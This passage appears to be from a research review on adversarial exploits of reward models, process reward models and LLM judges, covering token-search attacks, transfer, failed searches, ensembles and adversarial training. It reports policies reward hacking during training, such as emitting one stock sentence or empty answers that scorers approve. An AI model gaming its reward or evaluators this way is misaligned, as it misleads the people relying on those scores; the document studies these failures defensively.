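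Scores also need a common scale, since raw rewards from two models are not comparable. One simple scale sets the average random response at 0 and the average GPT-5 answer at 1:

(reward − random average) / (GPT-5 average − random average).

On this scale, the reshuffled-vocabulary attack by Zhang and colleagues scored about 2.3 on their Llama-based model and 1.4 on their Qwen-based one. A string that scored 2.3 on its source model but 0.8 on another would no longer beat a typical good answer but would still score far above random text, which a yes-or-no measure of success would not show.

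Each source model should also supply several strings, from independent searches. Wallace and colleagues tested "who" triggers on 1,109 questions, which is enough to measure how well one trigger works, but another trigger from the same source might transfer much better or worse. Their single-model triggers succeeded on 4.2% to 49.7% of questions with the ELMo version, depending on the type of question. Researchers should choose the strings before scoring them on the test model and report results for all of them, since reporting only the best of 20 would overstate the transfer rate.

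Because some models are easier to fool than others, it also helps to compare transferred attacks with attacks found on a seed copy of each test model. Yuan and colleagues give an example with two test models. Attacks from a third model fool the first 70% of the time, while attacks from a seed copy fool it 90% of the time. For the second, the rates are 50% and 60%. The third model's attacks fall 20 points short of the seed copy's on the first model and only 10 points short on the second, so the third model probably has more in common with the second, even though its attacks fool the first more often.

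## Whether a failed search means a robust model

A search can fail even when an exploit exists, because its gradients are misleading, it tries too few candidates, it starts in a bad place, or the score is hard to optimise. On the shared view, a model on which the search fails probably lacks a weakness common to other models because its training data or design was different. On the idiosyncratic view, if a search succeeds on one model but fails on a close relative, the exploit was probably an accident of the first model. Both inferences assume that the search would have found an exploit if one existed.

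### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem first. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's papers at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their developers had argued could withstand searches with full access to the model. Seven of the nine hid the gradient, which stops a gradient-based search from finding the classifier's errors but doesn't remove them. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on altered images, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack.

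A scorer that rounds its reward to the nearest whole number would hide its gradient. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a search can't use it to tell a helpful swap from a harmful one, yet every string that scored highly before rounding still does. Randomness inside the model can also hide the gradient, as can a very long chain of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. For steps like rounding, Athalye and colleagues computed the score normally but computed the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong but good enough for a search.

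They also listed five signs that a gradient search is failing:

- A search that uses only scores does better than one that uses gradients.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Some attacks fail even when the search may change the image without limit.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a failed search, but their absence does not prove that the search was good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had started to treat their absence as proof. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist and warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), 13 defences published after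 such guidelines still came with overstated claims of robustness.

### Token searches that miss known solutions

Searching is even harder in text, because the gradient only estimates the effect of swapping a whole token. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two token searches on problems they knew had a solution. One search solved 11.1% of them, and the other, which used the Gumbel-Softmax method, solved 3.1%. Tiwari and colleagues later used the Gumbel-Softmax method on process reward models.

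For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, the organisers trained a language model to produce 100 target texts in response to 1,000 secret triggers. Competitors received the targets and had to find strings that produced them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared several methods in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, scoring each from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's output matched the target.

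| Search | Match with the target |
|---|---|
| Universal-trigger search | 0.030 |
| Gumbel-Softmax search | 0.056 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, public code | 0.068 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.987 |

Someone who ran only the public code might have concluded that the model barely had a weakness that the organisers had in fact built into it. The starting string was one factor. One team found that a search converged much faster if it started from a trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and their targets had nothing visible in common.

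### Added tokens on three process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues report the most detailed null results for reward models. They searched on two process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one from Qwen, with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate at each step the probability that the solution will succeed, and the last estimate is the score of the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the solution's score is its lowest step score.

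The team took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and looked for one token sequence that would raise their average score. They ran the search over token mixtures, described earlier, for 1,000 steps from one random seed.

| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
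| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

The small Skywork model clearly has an exploit. The search found mostly mathematical connectives, such as "Therefore", and formatting tokens. The same 100 tokens also raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The same model scored both sets, so this is generalisation to new inputs, although Tiwari and colleagues call it transfer.

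They conclude that the larger Skywork model is partly robust and that the Qwen model resists the search entirely. Some of the numbers suggest a problem with the search instead. An attacker can always add nothing, so a search that ends below the score for no tokens has missed a better option. The one-token result for Qwen is especially odd because the choices include spaces and line breaks, and it would be surprising if every token in the vocabulary lowered the average by 0.3. The chosen token also slightly raised the average on the 2025 solutions, from 0.287 to 0.309. The 2024 set has only eight solutions, so two or three scores falling from near 1 to near 0 would explain its drop.

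Scoring every token, as Christian and colleagues did, would settle the one-token case. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and eight solutions, that takes only 1.2 million scores.

For longer sequences, the starting point matters. When the search on the small Skywork model began, its 100 unoptimised tokens had lowered the average score to 0.11, less than half the score for no tokens, so the search first had to make up that loss. If the same happened on Qwen, the search could have raised the score a lot and still ended below 0.658. Another measurement fits this explanation. On Qwen, the high-reward region around the 100 tokens from the search was 3.7 times as large as the region around random tokens, compared with 2.2 times on the small Skywork model. The search probably found tokens that Qwen scores much higher than random ones, but not high enough to improve on adding no tokens.

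### Model size

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger Skywork model resists because its internal representations are more spread out, so a simple string of tokens has less effect. One search on each of two models is weak evidence that model size affects resistance.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested the effect of model size more thoroughly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters from the Pythia family of language models, then used greedy coordinate gradient to find ten tokens to add to each text. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two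 words was longer, size made no difference. Results on a second family, Qwen2.5, were also mixed.

Size can therefore help, but not reliably. Howe and colleagues also found that the search needed more steps to reach the same success rate on larger Pythia models, but a similar number on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. If the Skywork models behave like Pythia, 1,000 steps might be enough for the small one and too few for the large one. Running the search on the larger model for 10,000 steps would help show whether the model is robust or the search just needs more steps.

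### Taking the minimum over steps

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the rule that the overall score is the lowest step score. They think tokens that raise one step's score lower the scores of other steps.

The rule certainly blocks one kind of attack. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, compare it with averaging the step scores. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with an average score of r̄, and someone appends *m* steps with an average score of ū. The average score of the solution changes by

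m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄).

Adding four steps that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.5 raises the average by 0.2, but it cannot raise the minimum, because the worst original step is still there. This argument assumes that the added text comes last and doesn't change the earlier scores. For Qwen, Tiwari and colleagues put their tokens before the solution, where they can change the score of every step, so the argument doesn't rule out an exploit in that case.

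Taking the minimum also makes the score harder to optimise, because its gradient reflects only the lowest step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the gradient favours tokens that raise the 0.2. It can favour a swap that raises the 0.2 to 0.6 even if the same swap lowers the 0.8 to 0.1, which reduces the solution's score from 0.2 to 0.1.

When scores are probabilities, those near 0 also barely respond to small changes in the raw values behind them. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its raw value is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001. If the search used an average over eight solutions, the solutions with the worst steps would hardly influence it, although they have the most room to improve. Optimising the raw values avoids this. A search could also raise the average of the step scores first and switch to the minimum later.

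Shihab and Afrin's experiment supports the idea that scoring a solution by its minimum step score offers some real protection. They attacked the same Qwen model without gradients. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, made the answer wrong, edited the text in other ways, and counted an exploit whenever the wrong version scored higher than the correct one. They found 44 exploits when they scored solutions by the average step score and one when they used the minimum. On harder problems the counts were 41 and 19, but the largest gain in score was only 0.020 under the minimum, compared with 0.232 under the average.

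However, the successful attacks on the average relied on padding, which the minimum blocks because adding scores to a set never raises its minimum. The experiment tested five types of hand-designed edit, and none resembles placing 100 optimised tokens in front of the solution. It is therefore good evidence that the minimum resists padding, but weak evidence about whether it resists the token search.

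### Training against the same scorers

Tiwari and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning test, in which a language model trains only on the scorer's ratings, against the small Skywork model and the Qwen model. They did not run it against the larger Skywork model, so that model's apparent robustness has not been tested this way.

When the language model was trained against Qwen, its average reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to give the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so a model that looks for the first wrong step finds nothing to penalise.

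A separate test of edited solutions helps to explain the result. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07. The score often drops when a solution contains a false statement but depends little on the question, so a response is unlikely to lose much for failing to answer it.

The token search could not have found this exploit because it had to keep the flawed solution, including its low-scoring steps, whereas the language model could drop those steps and write almost nothing. So Qwen may resist added tokens and still be easy to exploit by training a language model against it. Reinforcement learning uses only scores, so bad gradients can't stop it. But its success doesn't prove that bad gradients made the token search fail, because reinforcement learning had an easier problem to solve. A fairer comparison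 would be a gradient-free search for 100 tokens to add to the same eight solutions.

Taking the minimum step reward may even encourage near-empty answers. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution would avoid one only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a one-step response. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists responses with one step or none among the exploits seen when training on a process reward model, but still recommends the minimum. In the paper's experiments, training collapsed almost at once when the step rewards were added up, while using the minimum produced reasoning about as good as training on checked final answers did.

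Similar exploits work on judges. In a training run by Li and colleagues, a language model was producing gibberish by step 167 and empty responses from step 169, and the judge approved both. One of the openings that Zhao and colleagues tried on judges was the same sentence without the "Alright", and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it as a correct answer to 70.5% of the questions in one set. That judge and the process reward model both come from the Qwen family, which might explain part of the resemblance. But the process reward model's exploit also follows from its task of looking for errors, so other models trained for that task may well share it.

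The small Skywork model failed in a different way. The language model trained against it learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions, which scored an average of 0.641 on the 2025 problems, compared with 0.246 before training. Rephrasing these solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so the team attributes about 43% of the gain to style. The rest of the gain does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since so few of the answers were right.

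### What would make a null result credible

The most obvious way to check a failed search is to try a second algorithm, preferably one that doesn't use gradients. For the process reward models, greedy coordinate gradient would avoid mixtures of tokens altogether, and random token swaps would show whether the gradient helps at all. Restarts matter too, because one failed run is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a search that succeeds up to 95% of the time.

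The researcher should also increase the search's compute budget and plot the best score against it. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly with the computing power used, so a failure at one budget may only mean that the search stopped too early. If the best score is still rising when the budget runs out, the search is inconclusive. A curve that stays flat through a hundredfold increase is better evidence of robustness, especially if several algorithms level off at the same score.

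None of this helps if every search misses the same exploits. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests the search by planting an exploit and checking whether the search can find one. For each test image, the method keeps the classifier's internal layers and retrains only its final linear layer, so that at least one permitted change to the image is certain to flip the answer. It then reruns the original search on the modified classifier. It also tries random changes, to make sure that the planted exploit isn't too easy to find. The original search failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences.

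A version for reward models could work as follows:

1. Choose a random sequence of 100 tokens and add it to some flawed solutions.
2. Retrain only the linear head, so that these solutions score above 0.9 while ordinary solutions keep roughly their old scores.
3. Rerun the search with the same settings and the same rule for combining step scores.
4. Count any sequence that scores above 0.9 as a success, even if it looks nothing like the planted one.

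The last rule matters because searches often find a different string that works just as well. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning team's strings produced the target texts almost perfectly but were barely more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that such searches can audit a model for hidden triggers. Finding a different string is less of a problem here, because the aim is to test the search. If the search fails on the modified model, its failure on the original is little evidence that the original is robust. If it succeeds on the modified model, its failure on the original is stronger evidence, though natural exploits may still be harder to find than the planted one.

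A simple software bug can also make a model look robust. When Shihab and Afrin tried their attack on a Skywork model, their code could not read its step scores and returned zero for everything. They left the run out of their results, but a reader could easily have taken the zeros to mean that the model had no exploits. Testing the code on a few solutions with known scores before the search would catch this bug.

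Even a good search covers only the kinds of text it can produce. Shihab and Afrin illustrated the risk with an artificial set of 576 kinds of attack whose severity they knew in advance. Their search found 96% of them. After an idealised repair fixed those, the worst kind left was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start.

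## Whether ensembles and adversarial training remove the exploits

An ensemble combines the scores of several models, usually by averaging them or taking the lowest. This should remove exploits that only one model overrates, but not those that all of them overrate. Adversarial training tries to fix a single model by adding exploits to its training data as examples of bad text.

### Three reward models and one string

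Suppose reward models A, B and C share a scale on which each scores a good answer at +2 and random nonsense at about −3. A search against A finds a string that A scores at +8.

| Text | A | B | C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| String, if the exploit is idiosyncratic | +8 | −3 | −3 | +0.7 | −3 |
| String, if the exploit is shared | +8 | +7 | +6 | +7 | +6 |

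Whether the ensemble uses the average or the lowest score, the good answer beats the idiosyncratic exploit and loses to the shared one. The two rules give different results when one model's error is very large. If A gave the idiosyncratic string +20, the string's average would be about +4.7, enough to beat the good answer, but its lowest score would still be −3. The drawback of the lowest score is that a good answer can lose because a single model underrates it.

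The example favors the ensemble because the search never used B or C. Training a language model on the combined score searches for strings that exploit all three models, and some may exist even if the models share no weakness. In the earlier illustration, one string in 10^50 exploited a given model. If the three models' exploits were independent, one string in 10^150 would exploit them all. There are only about 10^102 strings of 20 tokens, so probably none of them would exploit all three. But there are about 10^306 strings of 60 tokens, and at the same rate about 10^156 of them would. An ensemble of unrelated models makes exploits much rarer and harder to find, but it can't guarantee that there are none.

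Real models probably share some of their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J models:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The simple model in the section on transfer had a shared variance of 1 and a specific variance of 3, so σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.25. Averaging three such models halves the variance to 2, and averaging five reduces it to 1.6. No number of models reduces it below 1, the shared part.

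If extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the score of the best-scoring of K candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the combined error. Halving v has the same effect on this bound as replacing K with its square root. If averaging three models halves v, a search through a million candidates against the average has the same bound as a search through a thousand against one model, so a developer who adds models but also searches through more candidates may gain nothing.

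Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal the error they share. If all three models overrate a string by the same amount, their scores for it are identical. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot separate a shared error from real quality, because raising the quality and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or checked answers.

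### Ensembles that differ only in their seeds

Two 2023 studies tested ensembles in language model training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built five reward models from the same Pythia language model and the same set of preferences. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the linear head and the order of the examples. A larger reward model supplied the preferences, and its score counted as true quality. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

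The first experiment sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved true quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. As the number of samples grew, quality declined when the ensemble used a plain average and the labels were noisy, but not when it used the lowest score or an average minus a penalty for disagreement among its models.

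Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the decline in quality, but stopped it only when the researchers also penalised the language model for drifting from its starting point. With these rules, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

When the language model trained on the plain average with clean labels, the variance between the five members' scores nearly tripled, because the language model was producing responses that some members overrated and others did not. Some exploits were therefore specific to one seed, even though the members had the same base model and data. The experiment reveals less about shared exploits because the larger reward model defined true quality, so a response that it and all five members overrated would have counted as good.

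In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the base model. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

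When one model chose the best response from a batch, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate that response, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Two models from different runs chose different responses from a batch of 16 more than half the time.

| Reward model used to choose the summary | Share of summaries that beat the original model's |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
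| Five models, same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the fine-tuning seed across ensemble members removed about a seventh of the losses, and varying the pretraining seed removed about a third. These figures are for averaged scores from the largest models, with a still larger reward model as the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to what the members inherit from pretraining. Five copies that start from the same pretrained weights probably represent an unusual response similarly, so they often overrate it together. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit biases from their base models, and suggests that even a new pretraining seed changes some of those biases.

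### Errors that every member made

Some exploits also worked against the more varied ensembles. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

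The preference data explain some of these habits better than others. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. But lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so their frequency would not have predicted that reward models would favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree mainly near the boundary between good and bad responses, and that far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Such shared errors would count against the idiosyncratic view, that scores far from the data depend mostly on chance. However, the members all learned from the same preferences and from samples of the same pretraining text, so they were not very different models.

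Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with a more varied group of four language models as evaluators: the Qwen model itself, a Llama model, a Mistral model and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Each evaluator gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the log probabilities. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened when the Qwen model was the only evaluator. The model had found solution templates that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

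Averaging logarithms sharply lowers a string's reward if even one evaluator gives it a very low probability. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.001, the reward is the same as if all four had given about 0.18. The collapse is therefore good evidence of a weakness shared across families, at least for fluent text. However, the Qwen evaluator changed during training, so only three of the four were fixed.

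Models also share many errors on text that nobody has optimised. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language-model judges carries as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on about 50 of the items (5.1%), but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

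In another test, Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score across five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Choosing the answer whose lowest score was highest gave 10.8%, and using the best single model gave 7.5%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but a comparison of all possible groups of the five models showed a modest benefit from using all five.

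None of these studies ran a token search for gibberish that the ensemble scores highly. A natural first test would be to put the scores from Zhang and colleagues' Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models on a common scale, then repeat their attack twice, once to maximize the average of the two scores and once to maximize the lower one.

### Retraining on the exploits

Adversarial training is also relevant to the dispute because it tests whether examples of one model's exploits help a newly trained model. After attacking a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful adversarial response with an ordinary response that had scored above average on the same prompt. They labelled the ordinary response as preferred, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process.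 After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

The two-feature reward model from the section on the idiosyncratic view shows how a few examples can have a wide effect. Its weights were w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.4, the second still at its random starting value. Suppose a new training pair has a preferred response with features (2, 0), which scores 2, and a rejected string with features (0, 50), which scores 20. With a step size of 0.01, one training step changes the weights by almost exactly (0.02, −0.5). The string's score falls from 20 to −5, and every other string that relies on the second feature loses its advantage too. If the model had a third feature that was zero in both responses, that feature's weight would not change, and strings that exploit it would work as well as before.

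Bukharin and colleagues reran the attack on each new reward model, which is a much better test than rescoring old strings. The attack's failure suggests that its exploits had features in common across training runs, such as missing punctuation, which the new models could learn to penalise. If the exploits were entirely specific to each model, a new attack should have found different ones in each model trained from scratch, and examples from the previous model should not have helped.

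Bukharin and colleagues also used the retrained reward models for ordinary language model training, and quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In a test with a simulated judge, the best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. Language models trained on the retrained reward models did at least as well in that test as those trained on ensembles. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

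Training on more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted because the examples were too similar. A narrow set of examples would also limit what retraining can repair. The attack steers away from exploits that the reward models share, so the added examples can include few of them, and a third round would miss them too.

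### Attacking the retrained model in a new way

The attack may have failed after two rounds only because this search could no longer find the exploits that remained. Howe and colleagues tested this possibility on text classifiers. In each round of adversarial training, they used greedy coordinate gradient to find ten-token suffixes for 200 texts, added the texts with their suffixes to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of the pool and clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with further training.

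The retrained classifiers also resisted a longer run of the same search. They resisted BEAST too, a gradient-free search that builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time from the suggestions of a small language model. BEAST is a different algorithm and produces longer strings, so the classifiers had learned more than how to recognise the output of one search. However, BEAST is also a weaker attack.

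Moving the string made a bigger difference. When the search placed its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger classifiers kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones gained less from training. When it placed them at the beginning, no classifier of any size resisted reliably, though the researchers ran this test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute. The classifiers seem to have learned to discount strange tokens near the end of a text, where all the training examples had them. Testing only suffixes would have missed the exploits that still worked at the beginning.

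At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, when the compute used for adversarial training doubled, an attacker needed more compute to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and the researchers think defence could eventually require less compute than attack if that trend continues.

No one has run a comparable test on the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained. Zhang and colleagues found much stranger gibberish, but they leave adversarial training on it to future work. Running their attack on a retrained reward model would show whether learning to penalise missing punctuation and patches of random text also lowers the score of a whole page of code fragments.

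### Why ordinary training rarely produces gibberish

A short calculation shows how strongly the penalty for drifting from the starting model works against gibberish. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, and π(y) the probability after training. The language model then maximises the average of

r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). A gibberish string g therefore becomes more likely than an ordinary answer a only if

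r(g) − r(a) > β × [ln π₀(a) − ln π₀(g)].

The bracketed term is very large for gibberish. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2, or roughly −10 per token. If an ordinary answer of the same length averages −1 per token, the gap is about 1,200. With a β of 0.01, the string would need a reward 12 points higher than the ordinary answer's to offset this gap, but it scored only about 2 points more than Llama 2's average.

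Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, but it was also 2,048 tokens long. At the same log probabilities per token, any β above about 0.0014 would make it less likely than an ordinary answer. The strings repeat themselves, and language models soon learn to predict repeated text, so the true average may be closer to −3 per token. Even then, a β of about 0.006 would be enough. (Reward scales differ between models, so a β that is adequate for one may be too small for another.)

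The penalty could still fail if some strings have huge rewards and are not too improbable. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, the reward can grow without limit while the answers get no better, but this cannot happen if the reward has an upper limit.

### Fluent exploits

The penalty does much less against exploits that the starting model already writes. Suppose it gives 8% of its answers as lists and training raises this to 50%, without otherwise changing either kind of answer. The drift is

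0.5 × ln(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.92) ≈ 0.61.

With a β of 0.2, the penalty for this is only 0.12 points of reward, so a small bonus for lists outweighs it. A stronger penalty would prevent the change but also prevent improvements of the same size. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, developers want the language model to depart from its starting point wherever that makes the answers better.

Results about gibberish only partly apply to fluent exploits. A reward model that overrates a page of code fragments is unreliable on text unlike its training data, but that does not make it more likely to overrate lists. Fluent exploits may also be shared by more models, because they use features that occur throughout the preference data and the pretraining text. The errors that survived in ensembles were all fluent, so we cannot infer from them that models also share gibberish exploits.

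Adversarial training offers the best evidence of a connection. Bukharin and colleagues retrained reward models on odd responses, many of them partly readable, and this delayed the decline in ordinary training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining adversarial methods. Language models trained with the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point than those trained with ordinary ones, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The judge may share some of the reward models' errors, so human ratings would be more convincing.

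When scorers share a fluent exploit, a small amount of outside information may help more than another scorer. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and put the correct answer in its instructions for some of the training problems. The collapse disappeared when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and accuracy slipped only slightly when it had answers to 1%.
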